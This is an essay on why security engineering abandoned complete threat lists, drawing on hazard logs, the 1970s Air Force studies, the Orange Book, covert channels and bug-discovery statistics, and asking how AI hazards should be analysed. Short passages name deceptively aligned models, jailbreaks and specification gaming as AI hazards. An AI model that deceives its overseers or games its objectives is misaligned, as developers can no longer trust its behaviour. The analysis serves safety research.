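# Why security engineering gave up claiming complete threat lists, and whether AI hazards should be analysed the same way

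## Completeness claims, accidents and adaptive attackers

Safety engineering and security engineering both aim to keep technical systems from causing harm, but they developed separately. Safety engineers work on accidents, such as a brake that wears out, a valve that sticks or an operator who misreads a dial. Security engineers work on people who intend harm, or who want something the system protects and do not mind causing harm to get it. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) draws the same line for artificial intelligence, using "AI safety" for unintended harmful outcomes and "AI security" for intentional attacks. General usage is looser. The paper points out that the International AI Safety Report of 2025 counts malicious use of AI as a safety matter, so a reader can rarely tell from the word "safety" alone which kind of harm a writer means.

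Safety and security engineering differ more in their methods than in their vocabulary. A safety engineer normally lists the ways a system can do harm and works through them, so the result is only as good as the list. A completeness claim is a claim that an analysis has found every hazard or threat that matters. Safety engineers still make such claims, with qualifications, but security engineers have mostly given them up.

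### What a hazard analysis produces

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) defines a hazard as any object, event or state of affairs that could injure, sicken or kill people, or damage equipment, property or the environment. It defines an accident as an event or sequence of events that causes unintended harm to a person, so harm that someone causes on purpose does not count.

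One of the ministry's examples of a hazard is a winch that can trap an operator's hands. Engineers who analyse the winch first list its hazards, then describe the accident sequence for each one, meaning the steps from the hazard to the harm. For example, the drum turns without a guard, an operator reaches over to straighten the rope, and the rope draws the hand in. The engineers then judge how likely the sequence is and how severe the injury would be, which together make up the risk. They record all of this, along with what they have done about each hazard, in a hazard log that the project keeps up to date for as long as the winch is in service.

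The ministry's project teams are advised to build the list using several techniques. Their online manual is the Acquisition Safety and Environmental Management System (ASEMS), and its *Hazard Identification and Analysis* (2021) recommends checklists, the accident history of similar systems, structured "what if" sessions with a group of experts, and methods that go through the functions of a design and consider how each could fail. According to the manual, no single technique is likely to be enough, and the reason for combining them is to "maximise the proportion of hazards identified", which falls short of a promise to find everything. The same procedure still calls on the project to justify that its techniques are sufficient to identify the full range of *credible* hazards. The completeness claim therefore survives, but only for hazards that experts judge could realistically happen.

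### How a safety case rests on the list

The justification belongs in the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal introduction to the UK nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers now write safety cases for aircraft, cars, hospitals and high-rise buildings. Such documents can run to great length, but with the detail stripped away the argument of most of them has this form:

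1. The hazards of the system that matter are H1, H2, … , Hn.
2. The risk from each of H1 to Hn is tolerable, and as low as is reasonably practicable.
3. Therefore the system is acceptably safe.

In British safety regulation, a risk is "as low as is reasonably practicable" when its owner has reduced it to the point where further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain.

Nearly all the evidence in a typical safety case bears on the second premise. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) describes the purpose of the document as showing, among other things, that all *identified* risks are tolerable. Suppose that the winch team tests the guard ten thousand times and the rope to five times its working load, but nobody has considered what salt water does to the brake. The tests are good evidence about the guard and the rope, but however often the team repeats them, they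 provide no information about the brake. The conclusion is about the whole winch, though, and only the first premise connects the listed hazards to the whole. If that premise is false, evidence about the listed hazards cannot establish the conclusion, however good it is.

The team can support the first premise only indirectly, by showing that it used suitable techniques, that the right experts took part, and that it left out nothing recorded in the logs of earlier winches. For a winch this evidence may be quite strong, because brakes corrode on one ship much as they do on another. It is also harder to check than the rest of the argument. A reviewer can find fault with a written claim but has nothing to inspect when a claim is missing, and ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, a guide to drawing safety arguments as diagrams, warns of this. According to the manual's procedure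 for hazard analysis, the worst outcome of a poor analysis is an "illusion of safety".

ASEMS's *Preliminary Hazard Identification and Analysis* (2022) notes that a project can take no *specific* action against a hazard it has not identified. General measures may still help. If the crew keeps everyone clear of a suspended load because ropes sometimes break, the same rule protects them when the brake slips, even if nobody listed brake failure as a hazard. As far as the safety case goes, though, that protection is luck, because nobody has argued that the rule is adequate for brake failure.

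The hole is much easier to see in arguments about AI. Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety argument for a frontier AI system, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. The top-level goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The argument addresses two hazardous events under that goal. One is that the model helps somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is that it is deceptively aligned, which roughly means that it behaves well under training and testing but is disposed to pursue other ends. They present this as an illustration and note that these are two of many potentially hazardous events. Even perfect evidence ruling out both would not establish the top-level goal, because a model might contribute to a catastrophe by a third route, such as an attack on an electricity grid. Analysts can draw on decades of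 logs for winches, but Feakins and colleagues write that it is currently unclear which hazardous events an analyst should identify for frontier AI.

### Threats, vulnerabilities and threat models

Safety engineers do consider deliberate attacks. The sample checklists in the ministry's preliminary procedure include "hostile acts" under enemy action, and list "viruses" and "security breaches" beside electromagnetic interference among the threats to programmable electronics. An engineer who reads "flammable substances" on the same checklist knows what to look for, but the single entry "security breaches" can hardly cover every method an attacker might think of.

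Security engineers therefore start from the adversary. In a draft textbook chapter, the computer scientist Fred Schneider (2007) defines a threat as a motivated and capable adversary who attempts to violate a system's security properties. Other writers use the word for the attack or for danger in general, but here it has Schneider's meaning. A vulnerability is an unintended aspect of the system's design, implementation or configuration that a threat can exploit, and an attack is the attempt to exploit it. For example, a developer who assumes that an input will always fit the space set aside for it has created a vulnerability, even if it never causes an accident because honest users never type that much.

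A threat model is a description of who might attack a system, what they can do and what the defender must protect. Schneider argues that deciding on the threats is the first step in building a secure system, because designers who start with the defences may protect against the wrong adversary. His list of threats, which draws on work by a US Defense Science Board task force, runs from inquisitive or unintentional blunderers through disgruntled employees and organised crime to nation-states. Devising an attack may take rare expertise, but once someone has packaged it and put it on the web, almost anyone can launch it. Assuming that users are not experts may therefore exclude fewer attackers than it seems to.

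The model also determines which vulnerabilities matter. Schneider accepts that any non-trivial system will have some, and he holds that a system can count as secure without anyone repairing, or even discovering, all of them. He thinks the defender should concentrate on those that the chosen threats could exploit. But he warns that it is risky to dismiss a vulnerability as unexploitable, because people develop new attacks all the time.

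"Threat model" has a second meaning that can cause confusion. Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, often use the term for an account of how an AI system might itself cause a catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues observe that this is close to what safety engineers call a hazardous event, an event that can cause harm. Below, the term has its security engineering meaning.

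### A checksum and a keyed code

Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference between accident and intent with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. Noise may corrupt the message, so Alice also sends a checksum, a short number that she computes from the message by a fixed public rule. Bob applies the same rule to the message he receives and compares the result with the checksum. They mention the cyclic redundancy check, which is common in computer networks, but a simpler rule illustrates the idea. Alice adds up the digits and keeps the last digit of the sum. To send 471, she computes 4 + 7 + 1 = 12 and transmits 471 with the checksum 2. If noise turns the 7 into a 9, Bob receives 491, whose digits add up to 14. He gets 4 instead of 2 and asks Alice to send the message again.

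The toy rule misses some errors. When noise scrambles all three digits at random, the result matches the old checksum about one time in ten. A longer checksum misses far fewer errors, and an engineer who has measured the noise on the line can calculate how many and decide whether that number is tolerable. Safety engineers follow the same procedure on a larger scale, and it is a sound one.

If Eve can intercept the line and wants Bob to receive 999, she replaces Alice's message, adds 9 + 9 + 9 = 27, and sends 999 with the checksum 7. Bob's check passes, and it will pass every time she does this. A longer checksum makes no difference, because the rule is public and Eve can apply it as easily as Alice can. The checksum catches nine in ten scrambled messages but none of Eve's, because she knows how Bob looks for errors.

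The remedy is a message authentication code, which Alice computes from the message and a secret key that only she and Bob hold. Eve can read the message and the code, and she may know the full rule for computing it, but without the key she cannot work out the right code for 999. She can only guess, and designers make the codes long enough that guessing is hopeless with any computer she could plausibly own. The defender's claim differs from the engineer's claim about noise. It covers any attempt at forgery by anyone who lacks the key and has less than a certain amount of computing power, and it does not depend on a list of forgeries.

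Eve can also record a genuine message with its code and send both again tomorrow. Bob will accept the message unless it carries a date or a serial number. She can break into Bob's computer and copy the key. Or she can telephone, pose as a new technical manager with an urgent problem, and ask for what she needs, a trick that Schneider describes for obtaining a password. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes method until something works. Installing a checksum, by contrast, does not make line noise produce more of the errors that the checksum misses.

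The lesson applies beyond message codes. Engineers often run copies of a service on separate machines in case one fails. If each of two machines fails on one day in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both fail on the same day about once in a million days. Schneider points out that independence is a reasonable assumption for physical faults but not for attacks, since an attack that compromises one copy will probably compromise the other. The second machine may therefore add almost no protection against an intruder, and may even make matters worse, because each extra copy of confidential data is another place to steal it from.

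### The safety pattern and the security pattern

In the safety pattern, engineers list hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each is, and reduce the risk to a tolerable level. In the account by Feakins and colleagues, they first scope the system and its context and identify the hazards. They eliminate each hazard if they can. Otherwise, they make the harm less likely or less severe by changing the design or the operating procedure or by adding protection, and a named person decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The process continues until the system goes out of use, so engineers can add entries to the hazard log after incidents in service. The method depends on the list covering the hazards that matter and on their likelihoods staying roughly the same once the protection is in place. Both conditions held for the checksum at first but later stopped holding.

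In the security pattern, engineers assume an opponent who searches for weaknesses, assume limits on what that opponent can do, and plan for defences to fail. They decide who the threats are and what they can do, look for vulnerabilities within their reach, and either remove each one or limit the damage that exploiting it could cause. No step requires a full list of attacks. Schneider says nobody knows how to derive every attack that a given threat might launch, and he concludes that evidence of resistance to certain attacks never fully shows resistance to the threats themselves. Designers therefore isolate parts of the system from one another and give each part only the privileges its task requires, so that an intruder who gets through one defence does not automatically gain access to the rest. The pattern's weak point is the assumed limit on the opponent's powers, because the analysis does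 not cover an opponent who can do more than the threat model allows.

Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate domains. The separation did little harm for winches and message codes, but it is harder to maintain for AI systems. Some of their hazards come from users, including those who look for a jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to do what its developer meant it to refuse. Others come from the model's own optimisation. Training by reward repeatedly adjusts a model towards whatever scores well, which can lead to specification gaming, where the model scores well on the stated objective in a way its designer did not want. Lin and colleagues would sort these hazards by intent. They would class an attacker manipulating a model past its safety filters as a security problem, and a misaligned objective or a user relying in good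 faith on a model's false medical advice as safety problems.

That division of labour is sensible enough, but it does not settle how to analyse each hazard. Eve defeated the checksum because she could look for an error it would miss, and her malice only explains why she looked. A training process has no malice, but it also tries many variations and keeps the ones that score well. The remaining question is which of the two patterns suits hazards that come from an AI system's users, which suits those that come from its own optimisation, and whether some hazards need both.

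## How security tried to prove systems secure, and what it gave up

Before security engineers adopted the security pattern, they planned, around 1970, to certify computers in a way that resembled the analysis of the winch. They lost confidence that this would stop a determined intruder, and spent about twenty years trying to prove systems secure instead. They gave up much of that effort too, partly because of attackers and partly for other reasons.

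### Certifying a shared computer

Early computers ran one job after another, so a military installation could lock the machine in a vault and clear one job's data before starting the next. Time-sharing, which spread in the 1960s, let many people use one machine at once from separate terminals. Their programs and data now shared the same memory, and only software, the operating system, kept them apart.

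Operating systems already had to stop faulty programs from overwriting one another's memory. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson, who led a panel of experts for the US Air Force, argues that protecting users from one another's buggy programs does not by itself make a system secure. The systems of his day gave limited protection against accidents and almost none against deliberate attack. A 1967 speech by Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency, quoted by MacKenzie and Pottinger in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997), helps to explain the difference. Peters pointed out that some machines on the market stopped a program from writing outside its own memory but not from reading there. This protected users' work from one another's bugs but still let a spy read their secrets.

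In the same year the Department of Defense set up a task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works largely for the US government. *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970) describes how an independent group could certify a design by applying the safety pattern to espionage. The group lists every piece of hardware and software on which a security control depends. It works out how each piece could fail, how probable the failure is and what would follow, then combines the figures into an overall probability that classified information gets out.

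The task force had doubts about its own procedure. Operating systems were so large that nobody could test every set of conditions that might arise or list all the ways they might fail, so the overall risk would be very hard to calculate. Ware thought the most serious software risk was probably a loophole that the designers had not foreseen, which would be missing from both the list and the risk calculation. He noted that an attacker might search for one. He therefore wanted certification to include attempts to break in by competent people from outside both the design group and the agency that would run the machine. The task force also advised against letting uncleared users at unprotected terminals share a machine with people working on classified data.

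### Break-in teams and patches

Two years later Roger Schell, an Air Force major, commissioned Anderson's panel because he felt that Ware's group had described the problems but offered almost no solutions. By then several "tiger teams" had tried to defeat the security controls of real systems. In the first volume of *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), Anderson reports that every known team had succeeded.

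The panel did not conclude that better teams would produce secure systems. How much a team finds depends on its members' skill, and in the panel's view, a team that finds nothing has not shown whether the system is secure. Repairing whatever the team finds does not show that the system is secure either, because there is no assurance that the team found everything. Anderson describes a large system whose user and manufacturer made more than 250 changes to its operating system after a successful break-in. The changes took ten to fifteen person-years, including testing. A second team then broke in with less than one person-week of effort.

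The panel also estimated that someone who knew an ordinary system of the time could find and exploit a flaw for less than $3,000. Repairing all the known flaws would cost the owner about $500,000 and raise the attacker's cost to about $8,000, so the owner would spend about $100 for every dollar added to the cost of an attack. Rewriting selected parts, for $1.5 million to $2.5 million, would raise the attacker's cost to $100,000 or more. The panel listed attacks as "blocked" only for a complete redesign, at about $10 million. These were rough estimates, and the last was a forecast about a kind of system that did not yet exist.

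Multics was a better test than the systems the teams had attacked, whose makers had arguably given security little thought. Its designers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had treated security as a basic goal from the start. Paul Karger and Roger Schell attacked it for the Air Force, succeeded in breaking in, and published the results in *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974). They judged its design considerably better than that of its competitors, and good enough for a group of users who all held at least a Secret clearance, but not for a system open to people with no clearance. They also stated that a team like theirs can show that flaws exist but cannot prove that none do.

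Other researchers tried to make the search for flaws more systematic. The abstract of a 1978 report by Richard Bisbey and Dennis Hollingworth, in IEEE TCSP's online collection *Early Computer Security Papers, Part I*, describes a project that sorted known errors into types so that less expert staff could look for each type. The researchers searched Multics for one type of error and found previously unknown flaws. The method is useful, and modern versions of it find flaws every day, but searching for known types gives little evidence about types that nobody has described yet.

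### The reference monitor

Anderson's panel wanted a different kind of claim, so it proposed a *reference monitor*, a single checkpoint that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be a table, called the access matrix, with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use. If the cell where Bob's row meets the payroll column contains only "read", Bob's programs may read the payroll but not change it. The software that does the checking became known as the security kernel.

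The panel set three requirements for the mechanism:

1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. Every reference goes through it, without exception.
3. It is small enough for "analysis and tests, the completeness of which can be assured".

Anderson applies them to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. But programs had to call on GCOS to read or write files, and most of GCOS ran with the confinement switched off, which breaks the second requirement. GCOS itself could be considered the monitor, but it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Several teams had also already broken in, so it was not tamper-proof.

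This scheme still depends on a claim of completeness, but the claim covers only the analysis of the checkpoint, a mechanism its designers can keep small. Nobody has to list the attacks that a hostile user might think of, because the argument is meant to hold for any program that any user writes, provided that every reference passes through the checkpoint and the checkpoint decides correctly. Ware's procedure, by contrast, required a complete account of how a whole operating system could go wrong.

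The panel acknowledged that its claim assumed guards and locks around the equipment, protected communication lines, working hardware and correct identification of each user. If an intruder steals Bob's password, a monitor that works perfectly will still let him read the payroll. The panel also worried about trap doors, secret ways in that a dishonest programmer builds into the software, and it wanted staff with security clearances to write the security code in a controlled setting.

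### What an algorithm cannot decide

A correct monitor enforces the current access matrix, but the matrix changes as people create and share files. Suppose a file's owner may grant others the right to read it. If Bob cannot read the payroll file today, could some sequence of permitted steps, by any of the users, end with him able to read it?

In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman asked whether a computer could answer every question of this kind. It can, at least in principle, if nobody can add users or files. With three users, two files and three possible rights, the matrix has six cells, each holding one of eight combinations of rights. That gives 8⁶ = 262,144 possible matrices, and a program can work out which of them the users could reach from the present one. In a real system, however, the matrix can grow without limit, so the search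 may never end.

They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether a right can leak. One can write access rules under which the changing matrix imitates any computation step by step, and a right leaks exactly when the computation stops. An algorithm that could settle every question about leaks could therefore also tell whether any given program will stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

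The theorem rules out a universal checker, but not a proof about one particular system, and the same paper gives an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only a single elementary change to the matrix. The practical lesson for designers was to choose rules simple enough to reason about, such as those of David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, which dominated military work. Under their rules, every user has a clearance and every file has a classification. No program may read a file classified above its user's clearance, so Bob's friends cannot grant him access that his clearance forbids. No ordinary program may copy what it has read into a file that people with a lower clearance can open.

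### Covert channels

Information can also leak without anyone breaking these rules. Butler Lampson, in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure the program does not pass the data on. Among the possible leaks he identified *covert channels*, paths that nobody intended for communication, such as a program's effect on how busy the machine is.

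Suppose a spy has tampered with a text editor used by an officer with a Top Secret clearance. The monitor stops the editor from copying the officer's text into a file the spy can open, so the editor keeps the processor busy for one second to signal a 1 and stays idle for one second to signal a 0. The spy, who holds only a Secret clearance, times a small program of his own on the same machine, and writes down a 1 when it runs slowly and a 0 when it runs fast. At this rate, an eight-character password (64 bits) leaks in about a minute, and a page of 2,000 characters in about four and a half hours.

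Neither program has made a forbidden reference. The monitor may meet all three requirements and the secret can still leak, because the monitor's guarantee is complete only for references. To cover this kind of leak, an analyst has to find every shared part of the machine that one program can affect and another can detect, including processor time, disk space and the locks that stop two people from changing a file at once. That list might also be incomplete, but it is better to depend on than a list of attacks, because its entries are parts of a design that the analyst can inspect rather than ideas in an opponent's head. Designers cannot remove every channel they find, though, because the machine is meant to be shared. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe eliminating covert channels as infeasible in practice.

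### The Orange Book and class A1

In 1976 the Air Force cancelled its project to rebuild Multics around a security kernel, after the funding arrangements collapsed. Lipner (2015), who sat on Anderson's panel and reviewed the Orange Book in draft, explains in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that some senior Air Force officials believed industry would solve any problem worth solving. In the late 1970s the Department of Defense decided that, instead of paying for secure systems of its own, it would publish criteria and commercial manufacturers would submit their products for grading.

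The criteria came out in 1983 as the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. Evaluators at a centre within the National Security Agency graded products on their security features and on assurance, meaning the evidence that the features work. The reference monitor was central to the scheme. According to the Orange Book's abstract, the monitor in the highest-graded products is strong enough that most other components "can be completely untrusted".

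The Orange Book's highest class was A1, Verified Design. It required manufacturers to write a formal specification of the design, show by mathematical argument that it agreed with a model of the security rules, and use formal methods to search for covert channels. The guidance treated channels slower than one bit per second as acceptable in most settings and those faster than a hundred bits per second as a serious concern, so manufacturers did not have to close every channel. The tampered editor above leaks at one bit per second, the lower threshold. Even the highest class therefore included a judgement about tolerable risk, much like those that safety engineers make.

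The proof required for A1 also covered only the design, so the running system could still contain coding mistakes. Drafts of the criteria had a further class, A2, for manufacturers who proved the program code correct and used only cleared developers. The final version dropped A2, which made A1 the highest grade, and had only a speculative section on what might lie "beyond A1".

### Cost, delay and missing customers

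Expectations had been high. Peters guessed in 1967 that a properly designed monitor would cost perhaps 10 per cent more than a minimal one, and Anderson's panel planned to have a secure prototype by the end of the 1970s. The evaluation centre expected manufacturers to enter at the lower classes and move up as demand grew. The totals below are added up from Lipner's yearly figures for completed evaluations from 1984 to 1998. Several products were evaluated more than once, in successive versions.

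| Class | Name | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Discretionary Security Protection | 1 |
| C2 | Controlled Access Protection | 32 |
| B1 | Labeled Security Protection | 28 |
| B2 | Structured Protection | 6 |
| B3 | Security Domains | 5 |
| A1 | Verified Design | 4 |

By 1990, eighteen years after Anderson's study, only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had earned B2 or better. SCOMP had begun as a communications computer for the abandoned Multics project.

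Evaluation was slow and hard to predict even in the lower classes. IBM's security product RACF, which an early draft of the criteria had given as an example of C2, received only C1, apparently because it did not guarantee that a new file would be free of data from a deleted one. IBM's engineers thought the fix would slow the system too much. Manufacturers and evaluators argued about which parts of a system counted. One entry in their shared online forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators also began to demand detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the Orange Book required little design documentation at those levels, so manufacturers hired people to write documents that their own developers did not use.

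The larger problem was that few customers wanted the high classes. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system in the mid-1980s, then gave it to a security consultancy instead of continuing to sell it. Digital Equipment was working towards A1 but cancelled its evaluation in 1990 for lack of a market. Lipner calls that evaluation the last high-security one by a major manufacturer. Commercial buyers did not want the clearance rules at all. In 1987 a government committee required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92", and this did fill the lower part of the table.

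When the Naval Research Laboratory tried out a military message system built on the Bell–LaPadula rules, it found the system almost unusable. Designers made such systems workable by exempting certain trusted programs from the rules, but every exemption weakened the mathematical argument based on the rules.

American evaluation was open only to American manufacturers, so other countries had set up their own schemes. In the late 1990s an international standard, the Common Criteria, replaced both the Orange Book and its European counterpart. It also grades products by how capable an attacker they can resist. Around the same time, independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial products, and according to Lipner, evaluated products held up no better than the rest. In 2014 the American scheme stated that broad evaluation of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify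 its cost, and limited itself to testing narrowly specified functions.

### Whether "abandoned" is the right word

By the early 1970s, specialists had rejected the argument that a system is secure because a team has found and repaired its flaws. Their reason was that an attacker needs only one flaw that the team missed, and will go looking for it. Testers still run break-in tests, but careful ones now present them as a way to find flaws, not as proof that none remain.

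Nobody ever proved a whole large general-purpose system secure. In the 1990s manufacturers and the government gave up trying to get closer to such a proof, and cost and markets explain this more than adversaries do. Lipner attributes the shortage of products in the high evaluation classes largely to limited demand, and MacKenzie and Pottinger also hold that the market undercut them. As a builder, Lipner has some motive to blame the customers, but the sequence of events supports his explanation. The theorem of Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman had been in print for seven years when the Orange Book came out, so it cannot have stopped the work. Lipner also mentions no attack that discredited an A1 system. The flaws found in evaluated products in the late 1990s are evidence against the grading of features and documents rather than against proof, because 60 of the 76 evaluations were at C2 or B1, where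 no proof was required.

The two explanations are not fully separate, because the adversary helps to make secure systems expensive. A kernel has to stay small because an opponent will use any path the analysis missed. But customers wanted large systems with new features every year, and each change to the kernel reopened the analysis. Companies that did not expect a skilled spy had little reason to pay for this, and the agencies that did were too few to support an industry. Covert channels and the unworkable message system were technical difficulties that a bigger market would not have removed.

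Security engineering still uses proofs for small components. A descendant of SCOMP was still on sale in 2014, and in 2009 researchers went well beyond A1 by proving the program code of seL4, an operating-system kernel, correct against its specification. Such proofs need an exact rule and a mechanism small enough to analyse in full. "No program may read a file above its user's clearance" is exact enough, but "The model must never help anyone to build a weapon" is not, and a neural network with billions of parameters is not a small mechanism in Anderson's sense. The ordinary software that decides which files an AI system may open could still meet both conditions.

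## Why a searching attacker defeats a list

Most systems are too large for the kind of proof that researchers produced for seL4. Their designers list the weaknesses they know about, deal with each one, and trust that anything they missed is too rare to matter. That often works against accidents. Ross Anderson and Roger Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, describe a case where it failed against people. (Both worked at Cambridge, and this is a different Anderson from the one who led the Air Force panel.)

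With prepaid electricity, a customer buys a token in a shop and puts it into a meter at home, which then supplies the amount paid for. The designers of one such system knew that people would try to forge tokens, so they protected the value recorded on each one, but they left the tariff code unprotected. Anyone able to write to a token could set the price at a fraction of a cent per kilowatt hour, and the meter would then run almost for ever. The electricity company would hardly have noticed if a shop's machine had misprinted the tariff now and then, but the omission mattered because people could exploit it on purpose.

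### The attacker decides how many times to try

Suppose a designer's list leaves out one weakness, and each try by an attacker has a one in a hundred chance of hitting it. If the tries are independent, the chance that n tries all miss is 0.99ⁿ. An attacker therefore has about a 63 per cent chance of hitting the weakness at least once in 100 tries, and about a 95 per cent chance in 300.

An accident has one chance to happen each time the conditions for it arise. If a crew uses its winch in a heavy swell once a year, and the unlisted weakness has a 1% chance of causing a failure each time, the owner can expect about one failure a century. Engineers can work out such figures because the way people use the winch determines how often those conditions arise. An attacker, however, decides how many times to try. If each try takes a minute, he can make 300 in five hours.

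An attacker can also reuse any flaw he finds, however unlikely he was to find it. One of Britain's largest banks wrote each customer's PIN, encrypted, on the card's magnetic strip so that its cash machines could check PINs while the central computers were busy overnight. According to Anderson and Needham, nothing linked the PIN to the account number. A thief with a card-writing machine discovered that he could put someone else's account number on his own card, type his own PIN and withdraw the other person's money. The trick worked every time, and he taught it to other thieves. The bank eventually had to check every withdrawal with its central computers.

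However, each try costs the attacker money. If a try costs $50 and has a one in a hundred chance of success, he should expect to spend about $5,000 before he finds the weakness, and he will not bother if the prize is worth $2,000. A defender who reduces the chance per try to one in ten thousand raises the expected cost to $500,000 without removing every weakness. *The worst truism in information security*, an online essay by a practitioner on the defending side, objects on these grounds to the slogan that an attacker needs only one bug while a defender must find them all. Every large system has some vulnerability, so taken literally the slogan would mean that no large system is secure. The essay argues that skilled practitioners reason more like economists.

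A defender with an incomplete list can still argue that finding what it missed would cost an attacker more than the prize is worth. The Air Force panel was already reasoning this way in 1972, when it estimated how many dollars each repair would add to the cost of a break-in. A claim that the list is complete is about the system, which the defender can inspect, but this argument is partly about the attacker's budget, his skill and how much he wants the prize. The defender has to estimate all three, and a cheaper method of search can suddenly make the estimate wrong.

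### Ten thousand times the hours

A defender who searches much harder than the attacker may still fail to find the same weaknesses first. Ross Anderson shows why with a calculation in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He imagines a large product, such as the Windows 2000 operating system, with a million bugs, where a tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular one. The tester would therefore find some bug or other about once every thousand hours.

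Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer that holds a list of informers. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, whose job is to stop him, has the source code, dozens of people with doctorates and the help of allied governments, which together give him 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

After a year Paddy has found one bug. Brian should have found about 10,000, or one per cent of the total, so there is about a one per cent chance that he has found Paddy's. (Anderson prints 100,000 bugs and 10 per cent. Those figures would require 100 million hours, so there seems to be a slip in the paper.) Anderson's conclusion holds on either set of figures. After ten years Paddy has about ten bugs and needs only one that Brian has missed. The chance that Brian has found all ten is about one in a hundred on the printed figures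 and less than one in ten billion on the recalculated ones.

Anderson considers three ways out for the defender:

- Perhaps only one bug in a hundred affects security. Paddy then needs about a hundred volunteers to find a useful one in a year. Brian still puts in a hundred times as many hours as all of them together, and his chance of having found their bug is unchanged, because it depends only on his own hours.
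- One repair may remove many bugs at once. If half the security bugs are stack overflows, in which an input runs past the space set aside for it, a new compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) might remove them all.
- The designers could make the security-critical part small enough to search completely, as the 1972 panel proposed. Anderson doubts that the market will allow this soon, because strict controls make life harder for the outside developers whom a software company needs to attract.

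Only the second and third change the odds much, and neither works by finding bugs one at a time.

The model's weakest assumption is that all bugs are equally hard to find, so that two searchers' discoveries are unrelated. If some bugs are easier, both sides will tend to find those first, and Brian's extra hours become more useful. Brian has a 63 per cent chance of finding a bug in his first year if it is a hundred times easier to find than the average. Thor Lancelot Simon made this objection on a mailing list in 2004, saying that in his experience the bugs he found were very much the ones others were likely to find. Eric Rescorla, who had written *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), replied that how often people independently find the same bug was an open question that had not been studied enough.

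### Whether the bugs run out

Even on Anderson's assumptions, each repair reduces the number of bugs. If searching and repairing eventually exhausted them, a list of known weaknesses could approach completeness, and the attacker's extra tries would gain him little. Researchers have disagreed since the early 2000s about whether this happens in practice.

Rescorla used a US government index of vulnerabilities to test whether people reported fewer vulnerabilities in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0 as each product aged. He found no statistically significant fall, except at the end of each series, where he considered the data too incomplete to trust. He then grouped vulnerabilities by the year they had entered the software. Discoveries fell clearly for those from 1999, but not for those from 1997, 1998 or 2000. He concluded that the data do not exclude a constant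 rate of discovery, but this does not show that the rate is constant. With only 39 vulnerabilities for FreeBSD and 51 for Red Hat, the tests could easily have missed a moderate decline.

He also reached the uncomfortable conclusion that publishing a vulnerability along with its repair can cost more than keeping quiet. Attackers learn about the flaw too, and they break into machines whose owners are slow to install the repair. Suppose these attacks cost $3 million, and that if criminals found the flaw first, their secret use of it would add $1 million. Publishing costs $3 million for certain, while keeping quiet costs $4 million multiplied by the chance that a criminal finds the flaw. Publishing therefore reduces the cost of intrusions only if that chance exceeds 75 per cent, and for a bug like Paddy's it would be tiny.

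Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, used better data and got a different answer. They studied seven and a half years and fifteen releases of OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long prioritized security. Rescorla had inferred the age of each vulnerability from the versions that the index listed as affected, but Ozment and Schechter went through the source code by hand to find when each one had entered it. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported, 87 had been there since the first release they studied, and reports of these old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model from reliability engineering, they estimated that the expected rate fell from one report every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end.

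So the number of undiscovered old vulnerabilities does seem to fall, but slowly. Half of the old vulnerabilities that came to light had survived for at least 2.6 years. By the model's estimate, people had found 67.6 per cent of all the old vulnerabilities by the end, which would leave about 40 after seven and a half years of work by a team that cared about security more than most. The estimate is less certain than the decimal point suggests, because Ozment and Schechter tried seven models and only one predicted the data acceptably.

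Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that they also could not measure how hard people had been looking for vulnerabilities. If researchers had lost interest in the older parts of OpenBSD, reports would have fallen even if just as many vulnerabilities remained. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that in the Mozilla and Apache Tomcat projects, the number of people writing security repairs rose and fell in proportion to the number of repairs, so a falling count of repairs may not mean that vulnerabilities have become scarcer.

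Later work still supports a slow decline. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years, added nine years of data on the Firefox browser, and concluded that both had become less vulnerable. They also found that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. This evidence favours Ozment and Schechter on old code that people keep searching and repairing, so a list of the weaknesses in such code does improve. But most products add new code with every release, and an attacker can search that code instead.

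### Protecting one target moves the attack

An attacker can often choose which system to attack, as well as how to get into it. This undermines the second step of the safety pattern, in which engineers estimate how likely each hazard is and spend money accordingly.

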